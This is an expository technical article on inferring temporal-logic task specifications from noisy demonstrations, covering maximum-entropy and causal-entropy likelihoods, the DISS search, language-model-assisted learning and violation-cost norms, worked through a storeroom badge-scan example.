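The first term is the same for every formula, so it cancels in any comparison. In the other two, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replace the unknown *p* with the observed share *k*/*n*, which is also the value that makes the data most probable. The score is then *n* times

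D(*p* ‖ *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities *p* and *q*, respectively. It is zero when *p* and *q* are equal and grows as they move apart.

The learner has to estimate *p* separately for each formula because the formula determines which demonstrations count as successes. The same twenty people succeeded 85% of the time if the strict rule is the true one, and every time if the true rule is the loose one, **F** scan. A fixed ε assumes the same error rate under both rules.

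The score also measures how atypical the demonstrations would be if the demonstrators were acting at random, as Vazquez-Chanlatte notes in his doctoral dissertation, *Specifications from Demonstrations* (2022). The probability that a random actor would satisfy a formula at least *k* times in *n* attempts is at most e raised to minus the score. The best formula is therefore the property of the demonstrations that is hardest to attribute to chance.

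### Why the demonstrator must beat chance

Negating a formula turns *p* into 1 − *p* and *q* into 1 − *q*, which leaves D(*p* ‖ *q*) unchanged. The strict rule and its negation therefore have the same score, although only three of the twenty traces satisfy the negation. Under the negation, the other seventeen traces would be people's failed attempts to break the strict rule.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule this out by giving a formula zero probability if *p* is less than *q*. Random actions satisfy the negated rule 90% of the time, but the demonstrators satisfy it only 15% of the time, so the learner discards it.

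This condition can also eliminate a true rule. Suppose the site forbids staff to touch a fire hose that random actions would leave alone in 97% of visits. If one person in twenty brushes against it, *p* is 95%, which is below chance, so the learner discards the prohibition. Even without that slip, the twenty traces would support the rule by only 20 ln(1/0.97), or 0.6 nats, because people following a prohibition that is hard to break by accident look much like people acting at random.

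### The storeroom rules

The strict rule scores 20 × D(0.85 ‖ 0.1), or 31.0 nats. Every trace satisfies the loose rule, so its score is 20 ln(1/0.5), or 13.9 nats. The strict rule scores 17 nats higher even though three people broke it, so the data are about 28 million times as probable under the strict rule as under the loose one. Under the fixed-probability likelihood with ε = 0.05, the loose rule scored 8.8 nats higher.

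The result changes because the model accounts for how hard each rule is to satisfy by chance. Half of all random visits include a scan at some point, so seeing twenty people scan is only mildly surprising. The strict rule would still beat the loose one if eight of the twenty traces violated it, but not if nine did.

A rule that all twenty traces satisfy scores 20 ln(1/*q*), which exceeds 31.0 only if *q* is below about 0.21. If random actions satisfy the strict rule 10% of the time whether or not an alarm is sounding, the chance rate of the exception rule, alarm ∨ (¬enter **U** scan), is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the share of visits that begin with an alarm. The exception rule therefore scores higher than the strict rule only if that share is below about 12.5%.

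| Rule | Traces that satisfy it | Chance rate *q* | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17 of 20 | 0.10 | 31.0 |
| Loose | 20 of 20 | 0.50 | 13.9 |
| Exception, alarm on 5% of visits | 20 of 20 | 0.145 | 38.6 |
| Exception, alarm on 15% of visits | 20 of 20 | 0.235 | 29.0 |
| *true* | 20 of 20 | 1 | 0 |

### Chance rates and the size principle

If every action has only one possible outcome, all action sequences of a given length are equally probable under random behaviour, and *q* is the share of possible traces that the formula allows. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that the likelihood then coincides with the size principle. When outcomes are uncertain, each trace counts toward *q* in proportion to how likely random actions are to produce it.

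This measure of size avoids a problem with counting clauses. Adding a redundant clause to the strict rule raises the clause count but changes neither *q* nor the score, because the same traces satisfy the rule.

However, *q* depends on how the designer describes the environment. Suppose random actions include a scan in half of all traces of a given length. If the designer doubles the trace length and the two halves are independent, the loose rule's chance rate rises to 75%, and its score falls from 13.9 to 5.8 nats. Adding irrelevant actions to the list lowers the chance rate and raises the score, because a random actor then scans less often.

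### Few traces and narrow formulas

With few traces, *k*/*n* is a poor estimate of the success rate. A demonstrator who follows the strict rule 85% of the time has a 28% chance of breaking it at least once in two attempts. If she scans late when she fails, one failure in two attempts gives the strict rule a score of 1.0 nats and the loose rule 1.4, so the model selects the wrong rule. With five attempts, the loose rule scores higher only if she fails three or more times, which happens less than 3% of the time.

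A short run of successes causes a different error. After two compliant traces, the estimated failure rate is zero, so the fitted model assigns zero probability to a violation on the third attempt. If a violation occurs, the learner can estimate the rate again instead of rejecting the formula, but until then the model's predictions are far too confident.

The model prefers narrow formulas even when it has more data. If two formulas fit the same demonstrations and one allows fewer traces, the narrower one has the lower chance rate and therefore the higher score. In the extreme case, the best formula would be a list of the observed traces. If random actions had a one-in-a-million chance of producing any trace on the list, that formula would score 276 nats in the storeroom example.

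In the 2018 model, only the choice of candidates can offset this, because the model gives the same prior probability to every formula that beats chance. In the dissertation, Vazquez-Chanlatte warns that relying on the likelihood alone will overfit, and he adds a prior that exponentially favours small task descriptions.

### Searching the gridworld candidates

Checking whether a trace satisfies a formula takes little computation, but computing *q* can take a great deal, since it requires summing the probabilities of all the traces that satisfy the formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore designed a search that computes *q* as rarely as possible.

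If formula A implies formula B, every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B, so A's chance rate is no higher than B's. When the two fit the same number of demonstrations, A scores at least as well, and the program can skip B. (The inequality in the paper's lemma is reversed, but the accompanying text is correct.) The search starts with *false*, which no trace satisfies, and moves towards weaker formulas. It computes *q* only when a formula fits more demonstrations than every formula immediately below it.

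They tested the search on the grid of lava, water, drying and recharge tiles. The robot had already been given the task of recharging and avoiding lava, and a human operator gave five demonstrations to convey the drying rule. The candidates were 930 formulas, each combining the known task with one extra condition on the four tile colours.

The program found the intended rule: whenever the robot is on a recharge tile and has been in water, it must have visited a drying tile since it last touched water. The search took about 95 seconds and computed chance rates for 172 candidates, or 18% of the pool, at an average of 0.4 seconds each. It was about 5.5 times as fast as scoring every candidate.

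One of the rival conditions required the robot to be wet before it entered lava. The known task already forbids lava, so adding this condition excludes no further traces. The drying rule does exclude some, so it has the lower chance rate and ranks higher if the demonstrations satisfy both.

The paper argues that the model handles noise in the examples but does not state whether any of the five demonstrations broke the drying rule. The experiment is good evidence that the search works and that the chance rate helps choose between formulas that fit, but it does not measure how many violations the learner can tolerate.

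### Demonstrations that failed

An earlier version of the work, *Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), did include failures. In it, a simulated robot had to stay near each of two corners of a grid for a set time. The robot sometimes slipped into a neighbouring cell, and it broke if it fell off the edge. The learner had to recover the required time and the permitted distance from the corner.

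On a two-by-two grid where the robot slipped on 20% of its moves, only 58% of the 1,000 demonstrations satisfied the true specification. That specification still scored 665 nats, while the runner-up scored 224. The only candidate that every demonstration satisfied was one that no trace could violate. It scored zero because random actions also satisfy it every time.

On an eight-by-eight grid with a 5% slip rate, 85.4% of the 2,797 demonstrations satisfied the true specification. Several other candidates had higher rates, including the two closest rivals at about 95% each. But random actions satisfied the true specification only 0.03% of the time, compared with about 0.12% for the rivals. The true specification therefore scored higher, with 18,226 nats against 17,334 for the better rival.

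That lead depends heavily on the estimate of a very small number. If the true specification's chance rate had been 0.044% instead of 0.03%, with the rivals' rates unchanged, the lead would have disappeared. The paper describes estimating each rate from 1,000 random runs, but 1,000 runs can't give a non-zero rate below 0.1%, so the printed figures must have come from more runs or another calculation. The 2018 experiment avoided sampling error by counting the satisfying outcomes exactly with binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of true-or-false functions.

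### Testing the match with clause counting

Shah and colleagues claim that their complexity-based likelihood corresponds to this model, and for satisfying traces it does. If each clause holds independently with probability 1/2, a formula with N clauses has *q* = 1/2ᴺ. With *p* near 1, the ratio *p*/*q* is then close to 2ᴺ, which is the weight they use.

The maximum-entropy model gives a violating trace the weight (1 − *p*)/(1 − 1/2ᴺ), where Shah and colleagues use ε. The two weights agree if ε is about equal to the demonstrator's failure rate, 1 − *p*, or twice that rate for a formula with one clause. If their published setting of ε is read as a log penalty, it corresponds to a demonstrator who fails about once in 10⁴⁴ attempts.

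The coin-flip condition is harder to meet, because the template's clauses are not independent. Specifying a fixed order for eight pieces takes 28 ordering clauses, one for each pair. Treating these as separate coin flips gives random behaviour a 1 in 268 million chance of getting the order right. But eight pieces have only 40,320 possible orders, so the chance for a random order is 1 in 40,320. Counting clauses therefore exaggerates the evidence from each satisfying trace by a factor of about 6,700. The true dinner-table rule orders only three pieces, so the error there is small, with an estimated chance of 1 in 8 instead of the correct 1 in 6.

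The probability that random movement satisfies a clause that must hold throughout a trace falls as the trace gets longer, so it can't be assumed to be 50% either. If random movement keeps a person's wrists clear of the centrepiece with 99% probability at each step, independently of the other steps, the clause holds for 37% of 100-step traces and fewer than 1% of 500-step traces.

Even where the chance rates agree, the two methods treat failures differently, because the maximum-entropy model estimates a new success rate for each formula. For example, if all 71 demonstrations satisfy the true twelve-clause formula and its chance rate is 1 in 4,096, that formula scores 590.6 nats under the maximum-entropy model. Adding the fork-before-spoon clause, which 67 of the 71 demonstrations satisfy, lowers the score to 588.3 nats if the clause halves the chance rate.

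The true formula wins by only 2.2 nats, and it would lose if its chance rate were above about 1 in 2,350. Estimating the failure rate means the designer doesn't have to choose ε, but the result then depends on how accurately she can work out what random table-setting looks like.

### Random failures and lucky alarms

Under this likelihood, the demonstrator fails at some overall rate and a failed trace is otherwise random, but real failures tend to be near misses. In the storeroom, half of all random visits include no scan, and 40% include a scan that comes too late. If failures were random, more than half of the people who broke the strict rule would never have scanned, but all three scanned just after they went in.

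The assumption suits a demonstrator who sometimes gives up on the task and wanders off. It fits a slip, a fast clock or a deliberate trade-off less well, because each produces a recognisable kind of violation. As with a fixed ε, only the number of violations affects a rule's score, so a pattern in the violations can change the result only if a rival formula describes it.

The exception rule describes the pattern in the storeroom, but it can still score lower than the strict rule. If alarms sound on 15% of visits, the same share as in the twenty traces, the strict rule scores 2 nats higher, so the data are nearly eight times as probable under it. An alarm makes the exception rule true whatever the person does, so alarms account for a large part of the rule's chance rate. The maximum-entropy distribution raises the probability of every satisfying trace by the same factor, including those that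 succeed only because of an alarm. It therefore predicts that 64% of visits by someone following the exception rule will begin with an alarm, as if she could choose to set one off.

If the calculation left the alarm rate at 15%, the exception rule would gain nothing from the three alarm traces and ln 10 from each of the other seventeen, for a total of 39.1 nats, well ahead of the strict rule. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) calls an agent modelled this way overly optimistic, because its predicted choices can depend on events that have not yet happened. The paper restricts the 2018 model to environments without chance and to demonstrators who fix their actions in advance.

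## Separating bad luck from bad choices: maximum causal entropy

The maximum-entropy model is optimistic about chance, which can lead it to predict reckless behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example with two routes to a goal that has a reward of 1. The long route always reaches the goal. The shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise leads to a state with a reward of −100. The plain model treats the agent as able to choose the lucky outcome for a fixed penalty of ln 2 in log-probability, although no real agent could make the shortcut work more than half the time. If the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough, the model predicts that it will take the shortcut, even though the long route always has the higher expected reward.

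### Entropy over choices alone

The entropy of a distribution is the average of −ln P, so it is high when outcomes are hard to predict. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a trace splits into two sums, one for the agent's actions and one for the environment's responses. Maximising the total can favour an action just because its outcome is uncertain. The 2018 model avoids that bias by starting from random behaviour in the real environment. But when it raises the success rate, it changes the probabilities of both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, which the demonstrator does not control.

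Causal entropy counts only the actions:

H(A ‖ S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁).

Each term measures how unpredictable one action is, given the states and actions up to that moment. It excludes later states, so the predicted demonstrator cannot act on events that have not happened yet. If every action has only one possible outcome, the two kinds of entropy are equal and the two models make the same predictions.

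The principle of maximum causal entropy picks the least predictable behaviour that still matches the demonstrator's success rate. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced it in 2010 for learning rewards, along with a recursion that computes the behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia apply it to specifications by giving a trace a reward of 1 if it satisfies the formula at the end and 0 if it does not. Write *h* for the trace so far and θ for a number that multiplies the reward. The recursion, known as a soft Bellman recursion, works backwards from the end:

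- When the trace is complete, V(*h*) = θ if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not.
- Before then, Q(*h*, *a*) is the average of V over the states that might follow action *a*, weighted by their probabilities.
- V(*h*) = ln Σ exp Q(*h*, *a*), where the sum covers every available action.
- The demonstrator takes action *a* with probability exp(Q(*h*, *a*) − V(*h*)).

(The paper's text below the recursion swaps the averaging and the summing, but the equations are right.) In this model, the better an action is, the more often the demonstrator takes it. Ordinary planning would use the largest Q in place of the logarithm of the sum, and she would always take the best action.

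When the rationality coefficient θ is zero, the demonstrator acts at random. As θ grows, her behaviour approaches the best possible plan and her success rate rises steadily, so a program can use binary search to find the θ that matches an observed success rate. Replacing the rewards of 1 and 0 with almost any other pair of numbers leads to the same behaviour once the success rate matches.

No value of θ can raise the success rate above the best plan's. If that plan works 97% of the time and all six demonstrations succeed, the program has to use a large θ that only approximately matches the demonstrated success rate.

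### One box or two

A worker on her way to the storeroom first decides whether to carry one box or two, and then whether to try to scan her badge or just walk in. With two boxes she cannot reach her badge, so she breaks the strict rule whatever she does at the door. With one box, trying to scan works 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, the people behind her push her over the threshold before she can scan.

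Trying to scan with one box has the value Q = 0.8θ, and the other three plans have the value 0. Working back to the start, the probability that she carries one box and tries to scan is

exp(0.8θ) / (exp(0.8θ) + 3).

Suppose workers satisfy the rule on 72% of visits. The right plan works only 80% of the time, so they must choose it on 90% of visits. This requires exp(0.8θ) = 27, or θ ≈ 4.1. The table compares the resulting predictions with those of the plain maximum-entropy model at the same success rate.

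| What happens | Random actions | Plain maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, scans in time | 20% | 72% | 72% |
| One box, tries to scan, pushed in first | 5% | 1.75% | 18% |
| One box, walks in without trying | 25% | 8.75% | 3.3% |
| Two boxes, tries to scan | 25% | 8.75% | 3.3% |
| Two boxes, walks in | 25% | 8.75% | 3.3% |

Both models give a total failure rate of 28%, but the causes of failure differ. In the causal model, nearly two thirds of failures are bad luck. In the plain model, the crowd almost never interferes, and a worker who tries to scan with one box succeeds 98% of the time, although the environment allows only 80%.

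The difference changes how a failure affects the evidence for the strict rule over the formula *true*, under which people act at random. In the plain model, every failure is 0.35 times as likely under the strict rule as under *true*, so it counts against the rule by 1.05 nats. In the causal model, a failure after a bad choice counts against the rule by 2.0 nats, but a failure after the right choices counts in its favour by 1.3 nats, the same as a success.

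This happens because a trace's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of its actions and its chance outcomes. The probabilities of the chance outcomes are the same whichever formula is true, so they cancel when formulas are compared, and only the choices count as evidence. Luck can still matter indirectly, since a person who recovers from a slip reveals more about her aim than one who never slipped.

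The same cancellation corrects the score of the storeroom's exception rule. The causal model does not change the alarm rate, so with alarms on 15% of visits the rule's score rises from 29.0 nats to 39.1. If success otherwise depends only on people's own actions, the strict rule still scores 31.0, so the exception rule now scores 8.1 nats higher, however often alarms sound.

### Computing the likelihood

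Running the recursion directly means listing every sequence of actions and outcomes. With four moves and two possible results per move, ten steps produce more than a billion sequences. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid listing them by using binary decision diagrams, which the 2018 model used for counting.

The method encodes each action as a few bits and each chance outcome as a series of fair coin flips; five flips are enough for an event with probability 1/32. Whether a trace satisfies the formula is then a yes-or-no function of one string of bits. The decision diagram stores this function as a graph, merging points that have the same possible continuations and skipping any bit that no longer affects the answer.

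The program runs the recursion backwards through the graph, averaging at coin flips and taking the logarithm of the sum at action bits. Where the graph skips *k* action bits, it adds *k* ln 2 to the value, because each skipped bit stands for two equally good options. It repeats this for different values of θ until the success rate matches. A demonstration records states instead of coin flips, so the program also has to find flips that would have produced each recorded move. It does this with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints.

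For a fixed formula and environment, the size of the graph grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

### Six demonstrations, one of them a failure

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the method on an eight-by-eight grid where the agent slipped to the left with probability 1/32. As before, the agent had to recharge without touching lava, drying off first if it got wet, but this time it had to finish within ten steps. Five of the six demonstrations succeeded. In the sixth, the agent kept slipping left and could not dry off in time. The learner received no label identifying the failed demonstration.

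| Candidate | Nodes in the diagram | Log-likelihood compared with *true* |
|---|---|---|
| *true* | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | −22 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | −10 |
| Avoid lava, recharge | 523 | 4 |
| Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | −2 |
| Recharge, don't recharge while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| All three | 577 | 27 |

The data are about 160,000 times as probable under the true specification as under the next-best one, a log-likelihood difference of 12 nats. The program built each diagram in two seconds or less.

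The negative scores show that scores in the causal model depend on more than the number of successes. All six demonstrations apparently avoided lava, and in the plain model a formula that every demonstration satisfies cannot score below *true*. In the causal model, "avoid lava" scores −22, probably because the demonstrators passed close to lava on their way to the charger. Someone who only wanted to avoid lava would have had no reason to risk a slip there.

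A second test used only one failed demonstration. The agent was trying to reach a recharging tile while avoiding lava, but the wind blew it off course. With the success rate fixed at 90%, the causal model made the correct specification more than three times as likely as either of its two parts alone, or as the trivial specification *true*. The plain model ranked the correct specification last.

The plain model could hardly have done otherwise. At a 90% success rate it gives a violating trace the weight 0.1/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the random satisfaction rate. This weight is smallest for the formula that random actions satisfy least often, so a lone failure always counts most heavily against the most demanding formula. (The paper gives the plain model's scores as −2.83, −3.16 and −3.17. They are probably in bits, because the natural logarithm of this weight cannot be below −2.3.)

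These tests are small. The experimenters supplied the success rate in the second, since one failure on its own would suggest a rate of zero. They also wrote all the candidates themselves, and the paper leaves open how a program should find good ones.

### Using surprise to find the next candidate

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced DISS, a method that uses the demonstrations to guide its search. It searches for deterministic finite automata instead of formulas. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states, reads a trace one step at a time, and accepts or rejects it at the end. Every LTL formula over finite traces has an equivalent automaton.

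DISS assumes that the demonstrator satisfies the true specification with some probability, called its competence, which the designer can set or estimate. The surprise of a demonstration is −ln P, where P is its probability under the causal model for the current candidate. The search tries to minimise an energy, which is the number of bits needed to write the automaton down plus the total surprise, so it favours simple tasks under which the demonstrations are fairly probable.

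In the paper's example, a robot slips into water, goes up to a drying tile and then heads down towards a charger. Suppose the current candidate specification is "avoid lava and recharge". The trip to the drying tile is then surprising, because a direct route to the charger was open. The trip would make sense if the direct route were not acceptable, so DISS labels that route as rejected and searches for a new automaton that agrees with the label. The simplest such automata are likely to include the rule that a wet robot must dry off before recharging.

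To find such places automatically, the program looks at every point where a path could leave the demonstrated ones. Write V*ₖ* for the average or combined value of the ways of leaving at point *k*. The total surprise changes with V*ₖ* at the rate

Σ (*pᵢₖ* − *pⱼₖ*),

where the sum covers every action in the demonstrations, *i* is the point just before the action and *j* the point just after it. The number *pᵢₖ* is the probability that someone at *i*, acting on the current candidate, would go on to leave at *k*, and *pⱼₖ* is the same probability from *j*. If the demonstrators' actions made leaving at *k* less likely, the sum is positive, and lowering V*ₖ* would make them less surprising. The program then samples a path that leaves at *k* and satisfies the candidate, and labels it as rejected. If the sum is negative, it takes a violating path and labels it as accepted, which makes the actions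 actually taken look less risky. (The printed formula for choosing *k* has a minus sign that would favour the points with the least effect, contrary to the paper's own example.)

An existing SAT-based learner then lists the 20 smallest automata that agree with all the invented labels, and DISS picks one at random, strongly favoring smaller ones. Some labels will be wrong, so the search must be able to abandon them. It uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often over time, and it returns to one of the best earlier candidates every ten rounds.

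### Tests with slips and unfinished paths

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the lava-and-water grid with a downward wind that blew with probability 1/32. In one test the program received two complete demonstrations and could propose any automaton over the four tile colours. In the other it received one unfinished demonstration, which stopped before the charger, and was given the information that the task involved recharging and avoiding lava. The model can use an unfinished path because it assigns a probability to each action as it happens.

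In both tests, DISS found low-energy automata in fewer rounds than a method that listed automata from the smallest upwards and one that chose the points of departure at random. With the unfinished demonstration, it needed fewer than six rounds. With two demonstrations, DISS took 542 seconds, compared with 617 for listing and 764 for random choice.

The best automata included the drying rule but differed from the true task in other ways, notably in which traces they accepted after certain tiles. The grid and the 15-step limit made many of these automata impossible to tell apart, and some had exactly the same energy. As the paper points out, a learner also cannot discover that a task forbids lava if the environment has no lava.

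None of the demonstrations ended in failure, though one robot slipped into the water before recovering. The tests therefore show that DISS can learn from how a demonstrator responds to bad luck, but not how it handles a demonstrator who breaks the rule.

### Later versions, and a language model as teacher

*Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2022) kept the demonstrator model but replaced the single automaton with several small ones that must all accept a trace. On the same grid, this method recovered the demonstrated task exactly, using fewer than 60 invented labels and about as much time as the original. A task made of separate rules is simpler to describe with several automata than with one, so the preference for short descriptions now favoured the right answer.

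*L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi et al., 2024) adds a written description of the task and a language model to interpret it. In each round of DISS, the automaton learner can query the language model about whether a sequence of tiles is acceptable, and the model must output "yes", "no" or "unsure". The tests used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from late 2023, with two demonstrations and up to 32 queries per round. In some runs, the description left out the drying rule.

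Runs without questions, which are the same as the original DISS, never reached an energy as low as the true task's before the search ended. Runs with more questions tended to do better, and many found exactly the right automaton. The demonstrations still mattered, since even when the description contained all three rules, the program needed between 5 and 15 rounds of DISS to find a good automaton.

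The language model is another source of error. A printed log shows it accepting several sequences after checking only one of the three rules. The automaton learner has to match every answer, so a wrong one can distort that round's candidate. Letting the model answer "unsure" improved the results, since it otherwise tended to guess. The demonstrations provide a second check, because an automaton that makes them surprising has high energy and loses to lower-energy candidates from other rounds. Current language models would probably make fewer mistakes than Mixtral did, but the experiment does not show how many mistakes the search can tolerate.

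*Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT to turn a person's explanation into candidate formulas, which a constraint solver then repairs to fit the traces better. This combination produced better formulas than the language model alone in 12 of 17 case studies. The method can tolerate some misfit because it accepts a formula whose average fit is above a set level, but it does not model why a trace would violate the rule.

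*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) uses probabilities to describe which acceptable route the demonstrator prefers. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) defines a demonstration as a sequence that achieves the task, which excludes failed attempts.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same soft recursion. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that gives rewards based on what has happened so far. If a demonstrator in the same place behaves differently after two different histories, the machine must have been in different states. They prove that a learner who knows the exact action probabilities for long enough histories can use this to recover the machine, up to differences that no behaviour could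 reveal. In a finite set of demonstrations, action frequencies after two histories can differ by chance alone, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

### How well "noisily rational" describes people

All these methods assume that a demonstrator is noisily rational, meaning she makes errors, but less often the more they reduce her chance of success. The rationality coefficient controls how strong this effect is. DISS fixes it at 10, which makes a final action that lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points about 7 times rarer than the better one, and an action that turns certain success into certain failure 22,000 times rarer. The model also assumes that everyone knows how the environment behaves, and that one coefficient describes the whole demonstration.

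People's mistakes often follow a pattern, but the model assumes they are independent. Gleave and Toyer defend this assumption on practical grounds. People frequently depart from the best plan in complicated tasks, and a model that allows random mistakes gives every possible demonstration some probability, so an odd action cannot stop the calculation. This is a good reason not to require perfect behaviour, but a weaker reason to treat habitual mistakes as independent. Suppose a worker carries two boxes out of habit. With the success rate held at 72%, each of her visits adds 2.0 nats of evidence against the strict rule, so ten visits add 20 nats, although they all reflect the same habit.

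A single coefficient also fits badly when people are careful about some steps and careless about others. Suppose a worker picks up one box or two at random but always tries to scan if she has a hand free, and she succeeds on 40% of visits. The model can match that success rate, but it then predicts that on one visit in six she will carry one box and walk in without trying to scan, which she never does. A separate coefficient for each step would describe her correctly, but the learner would then have to estimate more coefficients from the same few demonstrations.

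The recursion uses the true probability of each outcome, so it assumes that the demonstrator knows these probabilities. A worker who wrongly believes that she can reach her badge with two boxes in her arms is trying to follow the rule, but under the model her choice counts as evidence that she cares little about it. Replacing the true probabilities with the ones she believes would solve this if her beliefs were available to the learner.

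DISS originally depended on the Luce choice axiom, which requires that no two available actions be interchangeable. This matters because the soft recursion adds up options, so describing the same behaviour in more detail can change its predictions. If "walk in, left foot first" and "walk in, right foot first" are listed as separate actions, the box example has five failing plans instead of three. With θ unchanged, the probability of the right plan drops from 90% to 84%. Adjusting θ to match the success rate restores the 90%, but the failures are now distributed differently.

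Duplicate actions do more harm in DISS, because the search may treat one of two identical actions as a departure from the other. It can then label a path as rejected even though it is equivalent to the successful demonstration. To prevent this, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues have the program start by treating all the actions at each point as the same, and separate two of them only when some candidate gives them different values. This removes exact duplicates but does not determine how finely to divide actions that differ slightly.

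The model fits deliberate violations worst. One example is the worker who sees an injured colleague through the glass and goes straight in, carrying one box and with a hand free. At the coefficient from the box example, walking in from that position has a probability of 1 in 28, so the model treats her deliberate choice as a rare lapse. The recursion rewards only one formula, so it cannot represent another aim that mattered more to her.

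## Counting violations when norms conflict

A worker who sees an injured colleague cannot both scan before going in and help immediately. To describe her choice to skip the scan, a model has to give each violation a size, so that breaking one rule can be the best available act. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, proposed such a measure for learning a single formula. They later extended it to agents that follow several norms (moral or social rules), which can conflict.

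### The violation cost

A robot that leaves a room dirty for one minute breaks the rule "always clean", and so does a robot that never cleans. To tell them apart, Kasenberg and Scheutz count how many time steps one would have to delete from a trace before it satisfied the formula. They call the result the violation cost:

Viol(φ, *w*) = min Σ γᵗ,

where the sum covers the deleted steps *t*, counted from zero, and the minimum covers every set of deletions that leaves a trace satisfying φ. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later violations count for less. It also keeps the cost finite for traces that never end, which this paper uses instead of finite ones. With γ = 0.99, a trace that breaks "always clean" only at step 3 has a cost of 0.97, and one that breaks it at every step has a cost of 100.

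This measure has some odd consequences for rules about order. If someone enters the storeroom at step 1 and scans at step 2, deleting the entry satisfies the strict rule, ¬enter **U** scan, so the cost is 0.99. The cost is the same if they scan an hour later. But if they never scan, no deletion can supply the missing scan, so the trace gets the maximum cost of 100. The cost also depends on the choice of propositions. If the log recorded "inside the room" at every step instead of the moment of entry, an hour's delay would have a much higher cost than a one-second delay.

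### Running the automaton alongside the task

To compare demonstrators with random behaviour, the program needs the expected violation cost of a way of acting, not just the cost of one trace. Kasenberg and Scheutz translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an endless trace and accepts or rejects it based on which states it visits infinitely often. They combine this automaton with the Markov decision process, which models the environment by giving the probability of each outcome of each action. A state of this product is a pair (*s*, *q*), where *s* is the environment's state and *q* is the automaton's state, which tracks progress through the formula.

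After each move, the agent has two options. It can *keep* the step, so that the automaton reads it as usual, or *suspend* it, so that the automaton stays where it was and the agent pays 1. The expected cost of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) satisfies

V(*s*, *q*) = average of min{1 + γV(*s*′, *q*), γV(*s*′, *q*′)},

where *s*′ is the next environment state and *q*′ is the automaton state after reading it. The average covers the policy's actions and their possible outcomes. The program repeats this update until the values settle. If the automaton can no longer accept whatever the agent does, the program assigns the maximum cost, 1/(1 − γ). Without that penalty, keeping every step would always be free.

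### Fewer violations than random behaviour

A formula explains the demonstrations well if the demonstrator violates it much less than a random agent would. For *m* traces, the state-based objective is

Σ Viol(φ, *wᵢ*) − *m* × Viol(φ, random),

and lower is better. Recordings are finite, so Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts randomly after each one ends. Subtracting the random agent's cost does a similar job to the random satisfaction rate in the maximum-entropy model, since a formula that nobody can violate scores zero.

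The action-based objective depends on what the demonstrator tried to do. For each product state, the program lists every action the demonstrator took there at least once. It then computes the expected cost of an agent that picks at random from those lists, and subtracts the random agent's cost.

Judging formulas by fit alone would favour long ones, so the program also counts the symbols in each formula. It keeps the two measures separate and returns every Pareto-efficient formula it finds, meaning one that no other formula beats on fit or length without doing worse on the other. The user then chooses among these formulas.

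In the storeroom, suppose that entering before the scan counts as one violating step, a visit without a scan counts as ten, and discounting is negligible. The average count for random visits is then 5.4 under the strict rule and 5 under the loose rule, **F** scan. The twenty accepted traces have a total count of 3 under the strict rule and 0 under the loose one. If alarms sound from the start on 15% of random visits, the scores are as follows.

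| Rule | Cost of the 20 traces | Cost of 20 random visits | Score | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 108 | −105 | 4 |
| Loose | 0 | 100 | −100 | 2 |
| Exception | 0 | 91.8 | −91.8 | 6 |

The program would return the strict and loose rules. It would drop the exception rule, alarm ∨ (¬enter **U** scan), because that rule is longer than both and fits worse. It fits worse because alarms excuse random visitors as well as staff, which shrinks the gap between the two groups.

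### A demonstrator that almost always fails

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in two simulated domains. They searched formulas of the form **G** φ using genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the better formulas. They ran the search 20 times for each objective.

In the SlimChance domain, trying leads to the good state 1% of the time and to the bad state otherwise. Not trying always leads to the bad state. The specification was **G** good. The demonstrator tried at every step, but its three ten-step traces reached the good state only once.

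With the action-based objective, **G** good was Pareto-efficient in all 20 runs. The demonstrator's actions make the good state twice as frequent as random actions do, although nearly every step breaks the rule. Some longer formulas fitted better than the true one. "Always good now or at the next step" appeared in five runs and scored −0.94, compared with −0.46 for the true formula.

The state-based objective found the true formula in only two of 20 runs and returned "always false", which no trace can satisfy, in the other 18. The paper gives both formulas the same score, −0.314, and attributes the failure to ignoring the demonstrator's actions. The tie does not follow from the definition. With γ = 0.99, the value they use in later work, "always false" should score 0 and the true formula, **G** good, about −0.85. The printed score equals −3 × (1 − 0.99¹¹) to seven decimal places, and each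 trace records eleven states, so the score may come from how the program treats the end of a recording. The general point about ignoring actions still holds, because three traces of ten tries each contain no success 74% of the time, and the demonstrator would then look worse than random.

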